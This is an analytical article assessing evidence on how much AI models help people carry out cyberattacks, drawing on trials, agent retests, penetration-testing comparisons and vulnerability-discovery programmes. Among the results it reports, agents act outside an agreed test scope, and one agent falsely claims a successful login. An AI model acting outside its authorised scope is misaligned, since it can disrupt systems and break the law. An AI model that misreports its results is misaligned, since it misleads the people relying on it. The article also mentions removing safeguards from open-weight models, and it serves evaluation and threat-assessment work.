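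Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both comparisons also leave out everyone who failed, so randomization doesn't ensure that the groups being compared were similar. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish slowly, they would have raised the AI group's average time, and the figures could understate how much time AI saves a given person.

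Half of the people with AI access had a model refuse to answer, and 40 percent of those people needed three or more follow-up messages. With the 157 participants split equally, that is roughly 39 people who had refusals, 16 of whom needed that many follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from commercial chatbots with their safeguards on. Attackers who remove the safeguards from an open-weight model avoid these delays, though the model may be weaker.

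### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

The uncertainty in a difference between two success rates depends mainly on the number of people in each group. If a share p₁ of n₁ people succeed with AI, and a share p₀ of n₀ people succeed without it, the approximate 95 percent confidence interval for uplift is:

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

In RAND's trial, the share of novices who finished the easiest chain was 18 points higher with AI than without. Suppose each group had 40 novices, about an even split of RAND's participants, and that 48 percent finished with AI and 30 percent without. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap would then be 18 ± 21 points, or from −3 to 39.

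The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. But it also includes an uplift of 39 points, which would more than double the novices' success rate. The result therefore neither establishes the 18-point uplift nor proves that chatbots don't help novices.

A trial's power is the probability that it will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. The table shows how the interval and the power change with group size, for a true rise from 30 to 48 percent.

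| People per group | 95% interval | Power, if p must be below 0.05 | Power, if p must be below 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 ± 21 points | 39% | 13% |
| 80 | 18 ± 15 points | 66% | 33% |
| 110 | 18 ± 13 points | 80% | 49% |
| 200 | 18 ± 9 points | 96% | 83% |

With 40 people per group, researchers would miss a real 18-point effect about six times in ten. The effect would have to be about 30 points for them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, which is the power trial designers usually want. To detect a 5-point rise from 30 to 35 percent, like the gain among technical participants, they would need about 1,400 people per group.

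The difference between the two tiers is even less certain. If both estimates are as imprecise as in this example, novices gained 13 ± 30 points more than technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues saw this as limited evidence that AI helps less skilled people most, as other studies have found, but their result alone only hints at that pattern.

The harder chains allow a firmer conclusion, even though the estimates there were not significant either. If none of 40 people with AI finishes a chain, their true success rate is probably below about 7 percent, because a higher rate would produce 40 straight failures less than 5 percent of the time. Uplift can't be larger than the success rate with AI. The limit is a little higher in RAND's trial because not quite everyone failed, but the result still rules out a large percentage-point gain on those chains for people like the participants using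 chatbots like theirs. A result that is not significant can therefore leave room for a large effect or exclude one, and readers need the confidence interval to know which.

Researchers disagree about how strict the test for statistical significance should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, and recommends reporting the size of an effect with a confidence interval, not only whether the result passes the threshold. The lower threshold reduces false alarms, but the table's last column shows that it also misses more real effects. That may be acceptable for a scientific journal, but in a threat assessment, missing a real danger can do more harm than a false alarm, so it is better for an assessor to consider the whole interval.

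*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues instead that regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single unambiguous answer, so researchers should record in detail how participants use the AI. RAND's findings about early questions and refusals show the value of such detail, since they help explain where the chatbots helped and where they hindered participants. But such observations can't provide the probability of success needed to calculate expected harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, recommends stating which effects a trial has enough power to detect.

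It also warns that people in a control group may use commercial AI tools outside the test, while *Principles and Guidelines* adds that participants may not follow instructions about using AI. Both problems usually shrink the measured effect. If AI helps every user equally, then:

Measured uplift = true uplift × (share of the AI group using AI − share of the control group using AI)

If the true uplift is 25 points, but only 80 percent of the AI group use the tool and 10 percent of the control group use it against the rules, the trial will measure 17.5 points on average. A larger trial would reduce the margin of error but would not correct this underestimate.

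### When an agent does the work

The user's hacking skill mattered much less in RAND's retest than in the trial, because an agent did the work. Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, using prompts that contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge. The agent still solved every challenge in under an hour, including those that almost none of the human participants had solved.

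A novice still has to install and run Claude Code, which some people would find daunting, though Sperisen and colleagues note that a chatbot can help with that too. They conclude that unskilled novices could probably exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now."

However, the models in the retest were newer and also ran as agents instead of giving advice. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effects of these two changes. The researchers studied 41 participants in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new CTF challenges. Participants could get help from a chat assistant that used three Anthropic models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5). The researchers then ran four autonomous agents on the same challenges with the same models.

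The best combination, a commercial agent with Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. With Opus 4.1, which RAND also used in its trial, the same agent scored 4,300 points and would have come fifth. So the weak result in RAND's trial probably came at least partly from how people used the models rather than from the models' limits.

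The chat logs suggest how this happens. Users with a lot of AI experience succeeded in 62 percent of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27 percent for users with little. Many pasted in the whole challenge and asked the model to solve it. When the assistant suggested a command, the typical participant replied with the result 23 seconds later, and participants rejected fewer than 1 percent of these commands. The expert who had written the challenges thought these users were acting as an interface between the model and the computer, adding delay but not much judgment.

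Inexperienced users also accounted for 91 percent of the errors caused by the models' safety rules, often because they had phrased requests badly. The autonomous agents did not have this problem. Some of the refusals in RAND's trial may therefore have resulted from how novices worded their requests, and safeguards that hinder a novice using a chatbot could do less to stop an agent.

Participants also trusted AI less after the contest and expected it to solve fewer challenges. They blamed flawed reasoning, invented facts and code that did not work. Yet agents running the same models had beaten most of the teams. Using a model badly can evidently lead people to underestimate it.

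Tang and colleagues had no control group, so they could not measure uplift. Their agents also got up to three attempts at each challenge, and second place went to the best of 12 combinations. The older, smaller Haiku 3.5 did badly with every agent, solving about 15 percent of the challenges on average. People were still better than the agents at reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its original source code. Skilled participants improved the assistant's results by adding their own observations and ideas, so expertise still helps attackers who have it.

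A much smaller study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), tested an agent framework with older models. It followed one undergraduate, a co-author, who had about six years of experience in running computer systems but none in hacking. Using the framework, mostly with Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, the student solved four of five challenges from an Austrian national contest. Schachner and Wachter compared the results with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the same contest.

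The student needed one hour for a challenge that took the others 2.3 hours on average, but seven hours for one that took them 1.8 hours. The agent could not operate a tool needed for the slower challenge, and the student had to do part of the work by hand. The fifth challenge was still unsolved after ten hours and 20 attempts. Only four of the people surveyed reported on some of the challenges, and many of them used AI in their own work. The study is useful as an account of how a beginner learned with an early agent, but it can't show how much difference the agent made. It does suggest that RAND's retest was easy because of newer models as well as the use of an agent.

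The retest also has limits. RAND did not recruit novices to run Claude Code, so nobody knows how many would succeed or give up. In at least one run, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which made the run cheaper and faster than a fresh start would have been. Sperisen and colleagues saw such leftover progress as a danger for real organizations that clean up only partly after an intrusion.

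The challenges were also passive, with nobody trying to detect or stop the agent. Sperisen and colleagues called for tests with active defenders and noted that AI may be helping defenders too. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides experimental evidence of this for one narrow task. It found that analysts using a Microsoft agent to sort reported phishing emails correctly identified up to 6.5 times as many threats per minute as a control group. Microsoft was testing its own product, and sorting emails is very different from stopping an intruder inside a network. Still, a study that gives AI only to attackers can't show how AI will change the balance between attackers and defenders.

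### How quickly a trial's answer ages

RAND's trial used the leading chatbots of August 2025, and RAND published the results on May 28, 2026. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it would have grown almost fourfold in those nine months. The retest appeared four weeks after the trial's results and described what agents could do as of April, so the trial's main finding was already out of date for agent users when RAND published it.

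A randomized trial of AI help in biology ran into the same problem. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR (2026). A rigorous trial can take many weeks, but AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. A company that waits for trial results may therefore learn of a danger only after release, and METR advised companies to develop safeguards in advance.

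A reanalysis of another null result shows why waiting can be risky. In 2025 Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks over eight weeks, with either AI models or the internet alone, and found no significant difference in overall success. Some people concluded that written advice can't replace hands-on skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for one of the tasks and found that only 29 people in the AI group had used the right materials and the right method. The original analysis had counted 56 as choosing the right materials, of whom only 12, or 21 percent, then succeeded. Counting only the 29, the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 percent.

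Many of the others had followed bad advice on a step that needed only a computer. The 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes, and they handled badly written prompts better. The trial's result was real, but weaknesses in the 2025 models were part of the obstacle, and newer models could remove that part. The same may be true of RAND's harder chains.

Switching to each new model during a trial doesn't solve the problem, because early and late participants then receive different treatments and the result describes neither model well. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version for this reason, although the result will then describe an old model. Participants also change over time. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who had run such trials, some of them in cybersecurity, and found that shifting user baselines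 and uneven experience with AI made results harder to interpret. For example, a novice who has used agents at work for a year is a different kind of novice from RAND's participants in 2025.

The control group's results go out of date more slowly because they depend on what people can do without AI. RAND's trial found that novices and fairly technical people almost never complete the harder chains unaided. Researchers can test each new agent on the same chains within hours and compare its success rate with that baseline, as long as the challenges and their solutions have not leaked into the models' training data. This gives a minimum for uplift without a new trial, because it leaves out whatever a person can add by steering the agent. Measuring that contribution still requires human participants.

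## What professional tests and red team reports show

The participants in RAND's trial attacked practice systems. Penetration testers and red teams attack systems that organizations use, or close copies of them, so their reports are more realistic than a benchmark or a trial. They are also harder to compare, because each report describes different people working on a different network.

### How a professional report comes about

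The client and the testers first agree on a scope, which lists the systems the testers may attack. The testers then choose how to attack those systems, and they report the evidence for each weakness they find and how severe the weakness is. The client's staff check the findings and decide what to fix.

Testers have no hidden flag to confirm that they have succeeded. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Automation* that testers have to judge whether their evidence supports a finding, whether a lead is worth pursuing, and whether the next machine is still within scope. Even counting the findings takes judgment. In their experiment, they treated two results as the same finding if the target, the point of attack and the outcome all matched. Two experts then rated the severity of 128 findings and agreed on 115.

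The main strength of such tests is their realism. A working network has forgotten machines, odd configurations and old software that nobody would think to put in a simulation. Their main weakness as evidence is that the total number of security flaws is unknown, so a report that lists eight doesn't show whether the network had ten or two hundred.

Two independent teams can give a rough answer. If the first team finds n₁ weaknesses, the second finds n₂, and m of them are the same, then:

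Estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, one group found 104 distinct weaknesses and another found 62, with 46 in common, which suggests a total of about 140. The true total is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy weaknesses, which inflates the overlap. Most clients hire only one team, so they can't make even this estimate.

Most reports have no control group, so they can't show how much AI contributed. Clients usually keep reports confidential, and the firms that publish results tend to choose impressive ones. Those firms sell testing, defensive products or AI models, so they gain when readers believe the threat is serious or their products work.

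### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) avoided several of these problems in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* by having people and agents test the same live network, which had about 8,000 machines and belonged to a large university's computer science department. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* identifies the university as Stanford and says many of the ten professionals had discovered critical flaws in widely used software.

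Each professional received $2,000, an account with a student's permissions, and up to ten hours to work. The researchers gave the same task to six existing agent setups and two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents, several of which can work at once, and a separate module checks the findings before submission. One version used only GPT-5. The other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the rest.

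The score for each tester was a sum over the weaknesses found:

Score = sum of (technical complexity + severity weight)

The severity weight ranged from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. Testers who exploited a weakness scored higher for complexity than those who only confirmed that it existed.

| Place | Tester | Valid findings | Submitted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
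| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 11 | 95.2 |
| 3–6 | Four professionals | 7–13 | 7–13 | 65.0–90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 11 | 53.2 |
| 8–10 | Three professionals | 4–6 | 4–6 | 39.0–53.0 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 7 | 38.6 |
| 12–13 | Two professionals | 3 each | 3–4 | 25.4–26.4 |
| 14–15 | CyAgent, two models | 4 each | 5–7 | 19.4–23.6 |

The other three agents found nothing. Two of them refused the task, although ARTEMIS ran on the same underlying models without refusals.

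ARTEMIS's second place doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. The mixed version also came second on severity alone, and third on complexity and on the number of valid findings. But each agent ran only once, so a repeat could easily have changed the order, and Lin and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was too small for reliable statistical tests.

People who doubt AI's abilities often cite a different comparison from this study. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as "only 9 vulnerabilities where human pentesters find 49." The 49 is the number of distinct weaknesses all ten professionals found in total, while the 9 comes from a single run of one agent. Individual professionals made between 3 and 13 valid findings, with an average of 6.9, so the agent did better than the average professional. Dahiya and colleagues argue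 for specialized security models, and their paper includes tests of their own company's models.

The pooled figure is still informative about teams. The ten people submitted 69 valid findings, and only 20 of those were repeats. Two weaknesses appeared in most people's reports, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. Together, the ten experts therefore covered far more of the network than any one of them did. Nobody has shown that ten runs of the same agent would do the same. Yu and colleagues found that people using the same model tended to follow similar attack paths, which suggests that copies of one agent would overlap more.

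The agents had a clearer disadvantage in false positives, which are reports of weaknesses that don't exist. Of the professionals' 71 submissions, 2 were invalid, compared with 7 of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS. In one case ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page. A client has to pay someone to rule out each false report, but an attacker may only waste an attempt.

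The headline of Security Boulevard's *For $18 an Hour Stanford's AI Agent Bested Most Human Pen Testers* (2025) combined the price of one version of the agent with the success of the other. The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour and beat five of the ten professionals. The mixed-model version beat nine but cost $59 an hour, close to the roughly $60 an average US penetration tester earns. Neither comparison covers full costs, because a salary is only part of the cost of employing someone and the agents' price did not include the researcher who watched them at all times.

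ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control product that they operated through a web page, but ARTEMIS reported only minor problems with it. This weakness could also be an advantage, as with an old server whose web page modern browsers refused to open. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into it, and no human did. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each one at least once, so it seems to have struggled more to recognize weaknesses than to exploit them.

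The study also allows a rare comparison between benchmark results and performance on a university network. On Cybench's puzzles, GPT-5 scored 48.6 percent in ARTEMIS and 45.9 percent in CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, the same model scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. The harness evidently mattered much more for a long search through a large network than for short puzzles.

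The conditions were still easier than in a real intrusion. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked. The test was also shorter than the usual one or two weeks for professional tests, and more time might have favored the people, since most agents other than ARTEMIS stopped within two hours. The researchers were judging their own system. Some of them worked for Gray Swan, an AI security company, and OpenAI helped fund the work with an unrestricted gift. They published the ARTEMIS code, which lets others check the system, but the university fixed the flaws before publication, so nobody can repeat the same test with newer models.

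### What newer models have done

ARTEMIS used models from 2025. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested two generations of another penetration testing system on three public practice machines. The older system used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and needed a person to type in its commands. The newer one ran by itself with Claude Opus 4.8 and solved all three machines, including two that the older system never finished.

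The difference could come from the model, the harness or the extra autonomy, because all three changed at once. Solutions to the three machines are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. The older system's failures are more informative. On the machines it didn't solve, it completed about half of the subtasks. Lovelace and colleagues suspected that it was losing track of earlier findings, so they gave both systems a better memory, but the results did not improve. In the failed runs they reviewed, the older system already had the evidence it needed but did not turn it into a plan.

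Yu and colleagues' experiment, published in November 2026, had a control group, which most professional tests lack. They matched 40 people into pairs by penetration testing experience, then randomly gave one member of each pair access to AI. Everyone had eight hours to test identical copies of a network in which only the outer section was reachable from outside. The AI was Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused such work.

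| Result | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average high or critical findings | 9.4 | 4.1 | – |
| People with findings on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | None |
| People who went outside the scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | – |
| Total actions outside the scope | 505 | 8 | 73 |

AI raised the rate of reaching the internal network by 50 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 24 to 76 points, using the same formula as for RAND's trial, so the effect is clear even though the experiment was small. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI made more findings and earned a higher score.

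RAND's earlier trial found much weaker effects, and several differences in how the studies were run could explain the gap. Yu and colleagues recruited people with penetration testing experience, gave them a newer model, and let it run commands as an agent. The best individual score nevertheless came from someone without AI, so a very skilled person could still beat everyone who had it.

The agent made more findings alone than the average person did with its help, but it never reached the internal network. Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that people and AI can achieve more together than either can alone. The evidence is thin because they ran the agent only once. An agent that reached the network 65 percent of the time, as the people with AI did, would still fail about one run in three. A stronger model might also need less help, as the Astra models' success on Zero Energy without human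 help suggests.

The 20 participants with AI in this experiment steered it often, intervening 1,131 times in total, or about once every eight or nine minutes each. In nearly half of these interventions, they told the agent what to do next, and in about a fifth, they restricted or stopped it.

Four participants accounted for 87 percent of the out-of-scope actions in the AI group. A tester who attacks the wrong machine may break the law or disrupt a business. Criminals don't have to stay within a scope, although careless activity can give them away. Professional results may therefore understate what the same tools could do for someone who doesn't have to supervise them so closely.

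Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, about 62 percent of them in security jobs. Of all respondents, 95 percent had used AI tools in penetration testing during the previous year, and most users relied mainly on agents. About 85 percent wanted people to stay involved even if AI could do all the technical work, most often to control risk. The respondents volunteered through security communities, so the survey may overstate how common AI use is. Still, readers can't assume that professional tests from 2026 show what people achieve without AI.

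### Competitions between people and AI

Competitions give clear solve rates because every team gets the same challenges. The NeuroGrid contest had 36 challenges in nine subjects and lasted 72 hours. Help Net Security reports that AI teams, which humans supervised, solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human teams overall. Among the top 5 percent of each group, the ratio fell to 1.69, and the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team.

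Hack The Box concluded that AI's advantage narrows as human skill rises. This may be true, but the measured gap would tend to narrow anyway because no team can solve more than 36 challenges. If a human team solves 30, an AI team can solve at most 1.2 times as many. The top 5 percent of the 120 AI teams is also only six teams. Hack The Box sells training, so it stands to gain if companies follow its advice to keep investing in skilled people.

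The AI teams' advantage was greatest on challenges of medium difficulty, and there were three challenges that no AI team solved. Among the top teams, though, the AI teams finished challenges several times faster than the human teams. An attacker trying to break in before a company fixes a known weakness may need speed more than the ability to solve the last few challenges.

Black & White Path's *AI vs Human Hackers* describes a small study by the security companies Wiz and Irregular in which AI agents solved nine of ten challenges for under $10 each. The study compared the agents with only one senior tester, so it can't show how they would rank among professionals in general.

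### Two commercial assessments

In *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, Irregular reported that models' success rate on its hardest private challenges was near zero until mid-2025 and reached about 60 percent by late that autumn. The challenges involved combining several weaknesses or analyzing systems with no public documentation. Because Irregular keeps them private, models are unlikely to have learned the answers in training, but outsiders can't check the difficulty or the grading. The models and harnesses also changed between measurements, so no single model accounts for the rise.

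Irregular sells security tests, so it benefits commercially when AI looks dangerous, but it also depends on AI companies as customers, and they may prefer reassuring results. Irregular's assessment was mixed. It concluded that models still struggled in large, unpredictable environments and needed people to set goals and correct errors. That described the models of late 2025 reasonably well, but the Zero Energy result shows that it no longer fully describes the strongest ones.

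Booz Allen, the US defense contractor that tested 18 models, went further. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), published in September, it declared that autonomous hacking "has arrived" and called for binding deadlines for critical infrastructure to prepare. Its Cyber Weapon Index is an average of two scores from 0 to 100:

Index = (vulnerability research score + attack progress score) ÷ 2

For the first score, a model looked for one planted flaw and one real flaw in compiled programs, without the source code. For the second, it tried to take over a company-style network, with and without a stolen employee login. Booz Allen checked each model's progress against network traffic and security logs, so a model could not earn points by exaggerating its success.

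Claude Mythos scored 80, and Grok-4.5 came second with 49. Three other models took over the network at least once, but only Mythos did so without a login. Averaging the two scores hides some of these differences. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, but it ranked above two models that did, because its average was at least as high.

The vulnerability research score is based on only two flaws, one of which was real. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* also reports that Booz Allen contradicted itself, writing that all nine leading models scored zero on the real flaw, then adding that Anthropic's best models had identified it and that Mythos had understood it well enough to exploit it. The article also notes that Booz Allen launched the index alongside a product for disrupting AI attacks. The company claimed that such methods cut attackers'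 success by more than 95 percent, but the figure comes from its own tests and nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

Booz Allen predicted that within six months most models would be able to complete a whole attack. In its October 28 update of the index, an early check on this prediction, three of the 30 models tested were at the top level, up from one but still far from most. The prediction is also ambiguous, because a released model doesn't improve by itself. It could refer to the successors of the 18 models or to the same models with better harnesses, which had already lifted Claude Sonnet 5 from 15th place to about the level of Mythos.

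In the update, the highest attack progress score of any Chinese model rose from 47 to 70 in less than two months, a more worrying result for threat assessments. The model that scored 70, GLM-5.3-Flash, can run on a user's own computer, where its developer can't monitor or block attacks. Some American models refused to attack at all, so their scores partly reflect Booz Allen's level of access rather than their ability.

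### Project Glasswing and the surge in vulnerabilities

Project Glasswing produced the largest body of professional evidence on vulnerability discovery. Starting in April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI counted publicly recorded vulnerabilities of high or critical severity at 21 notable organizations. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May.

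Partners' accounts were favorable:

- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of vulnerability.
- Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers.
- Palo Alto Networks, a security company, claimed that the leading models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.
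- Amazon's cloud division, AWS, found further improvements to make in some of its best-tested code.

These organizations know their own software and can tell a real flaw from a false alarm, which makes their reports valuable. But they chose what to publish, and several sell security. Anthropic, which collected some of the results in *Project Glasswing* (2026), sells the model. Palo Alto Networks' claim also covers models from several companies, so it is weak evidence about Mythos Preview in particular.

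Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. By late May, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. They judged 90.6 percent to be real vulnerabilities but only 62.4 percent to be high or critical. These results are better evidence than a raw count because people checked the model's findings. If the reviewed flaws are typical, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are high or critical.

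The results for curl, a data transfer tool that much of the internet relies on, were less impressive. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, never received the model access he had signed up for, so someone else scanned the code for him. The scan found one confirmed low-severity vulnerability. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier tools. But he praised the quality of the report, which described about twenty bugs with few false alarms. According to daily.dev's summary of his post, earlier AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes, and he urged other projects to use AI too.

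Epoch AI took the case as a sign that earlier tools had already found what Mythos Preview could find in curl. That is plausible, but a single scan with the strongest model evidently missed many flaws that a larger effort could find. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the scan uncovered 18 more vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old. Four were of medium severity and 14 of low severity.

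A second scan of curl, in November, shows how much a tool's apparent accuracy depends on who judges its findings. Anthropic's automated scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg wrote that his team confirmed only five, all of low severity, and classed 36 others as ordinary bugs with no security importance. So 41 of the 45 reports, or 91 percent, described a real problem, but only 11 percent described a vulnerability by curl's standards, which the project had recently raised.

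### What caused the rise?

The surge in recorded vulnerabilities coincided with Mythos Preview's release, but also with an increase in the money and people devoted to finding flaws. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model usage credits, and its partners assigned staff to the search. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company invited about 150 more organizations in June. OpenAI's own program, Daybreak, added to the total spending.

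The number of flaws found depends on both the effort and the return on that effort:

Flaws found = amount spent × flaws found per dollar

A 3.6-fold rise in flaws found could come from a model that finds 3.6 times as many per dollar, or from more spending on an equally good model. Spending would usually have to rise by more than 3.6 times, because the easiest flaws turn up first and each further dollar finds fewer. If the number of flaws found grew with the square root of spending, for example, an organization would need to spend about 13 times as much.

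Earlier models were already capable. The startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognize several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognizing a flaw in a selected piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, so this doesn't prove that the small models would have discovered the vulnerabilities. But it raises the possibility that many of them had survived because nobody had paid for a thorough search.

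Mozilla's results come closest to a comparison of two models. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests a real improvement, since the same organization examined similar code a short time apart. However, Anthropic's account omits the spending and staff time behind both numbers, and Mozilla's staff may have become better at using such tools.

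The user's skill seems to make a large difference to the results. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), Albert Ziegler of XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, called a model "a brain without a body" that works best with a skilled person in control. Researchers at Cisco got better results when they told models to make checkable claims and then check them. Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks warned that attackers would not face the same learning curve, because they already know how to exploit software. If he is right, companies' early difficulties with these models are a poor guide to how quickly skilled attackers could use them.

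A test at fixed budgets could separate the effect of the model from the effect of spending. Researchers would give an older and a newer model the same code, harness and staff support, then run each with a small budget and a large one. The table shows invented counts of confirmed serious flaws from such a test.

| Model | $10,000 budget | $100,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10 | 25 |
| Newer model | 15 | 36 |

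The full table shows that the newer model found about 1.5 times as many flaws as the older one for the same money. Comparing only the older model's cheap search with the newer model's expensive one gives a 3.6-fold rise, from 10 to 36, but most of that rise came from the larger budget.

Such a test would need several runs for each combination of conditions, because a model can find different flaws each time. The code should be newer than both models' training data, and reviewers should not know which model wrote each report. Researchers could also include some flaws that experts had found but not yet published, and measure the share of these that each model found. Ordinary professional tests can't measure such a share because the total number of flaws is unknown.

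A test's budget should cover reviewers' time as well as the model's fees. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws is probably that it produces fewer false positives and judges severity better. If each report costs $100 to review, reviewing costs $200 per real flaw when half of the reports are valid, but about $111 when 90 percent are. A test that counted only the model's fees would miss this saving, which matters because a shortage of reviewers is now the main limit for many software teams. By late May, developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

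## Why practitioners doubt the tests, and what incident records show

Professional testers got strong results from AI agents in 2026, but many practitioners doubt that tests of AI are a good guide to real attacks. Their main reasons are that attackers already succeed without AI, the tests leave out the hardest parts of an attack, companies profit from alarm, and incident responders keep finding familiar methods.

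### Attackers already succeed with simple means

Marcus Hutchins is a security researcher known for stopping WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked victims' files for ransom in 2017. In September 2026, he argued in *Machine Speed is a lie*, published under his pen name, MalwareTech (2026), that attackers automated much of their work long before AI. In 2003, the number of computers infected by the SQL Slammer program doubled every 8.5 seconds. In ransomware attacks on companies, people still do one important part mostly by hand, which is getting from the first compromised machine to control of the whole network. MalwareTech believes that criminals could automate this with an ordinary script but haven't bothered because they already succeed often enough. They can also buy most of what they need from other criminals more cheaply than they could build it with AI.

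Attackers have been getting faster, but MalwareTech sees little evidence that AI is the reason. The security company CrowdStrike measures breakout time, how long an attacker takes to get from a first foothold to another machine or higher privileges. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, but it had been falling since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

MalwareTech also used AISI's April results to estimate that each successful takeover of The Last Ones by Claude Mythos Preview cost $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several human operators. This comparison went out of date within three months, when GPT-6.2 Astra took over the harder Zero Energy range at a median cost of $168, although with its safeguards off.

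The best reply to the rest of the argument is that simple methods still require someone who knows how to use them. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that computers have separated ability from skill and that AI is widening the gap. In 1998, seven members of a hacker group told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Whether or not they were right, such an attack required their skill. Schneier argues that AI models can now break into networks with little detailed direction, so their users need much less skill.

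AI can also make one step of an attack more effective without any new technique. CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails as on traditionally written ones. And if the manual stage of a ransomware attack limits how many companies a gang can attack, automating that stage would increase the number of victims even if the gang's methods stayed the same.

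MalwareTech has spent over a decade studying criminals' infrastructure, including the source code of some of the largest operations, so the essay is good evidence about why established gangs have been slow to adopt AI. It is weaker evidence about newcomers, who had no successful operations for MalwareTech to study.

### The hard parts lie outside the tests

The second argument is that the test results are sound but don't cover what makes serious attacks difficult. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, AI models are good at detection but poor at deception, which attackers need to stay hidden. On this view, automation makes attackers more efficient but not much more effective, and the gains shrink as the stakes rise.

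Other practitioners point to failures in use. In The Hacker News (2026), analysts found that every AI attack they examined was technically worse than an average attacker's work. Some demonstrations worked only with security features turned off, and in some reported attacks the agent's claimed successes were false. CSIS adds that less skilled criminals often can't spot mistakes in the code a model writes for them. MalwareTech notes that real attackers want something from a network, such as data or a ransom, and that getting it takes many more steps than breaking in.

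Zero Energy answers part of this, because the Astra models worked out an attack that nobody had planned. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, gives a more general reply, reported by Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Attackers usually get a clear signal of success, since an exploit either works or doesn't, and automated systems learn well from such signals. Defenders often can't tell whether an action worked, and a wrong move can shut down the business they are protecting. Chismon therefore expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, which is nearly the opposite of the view in Lawfare.

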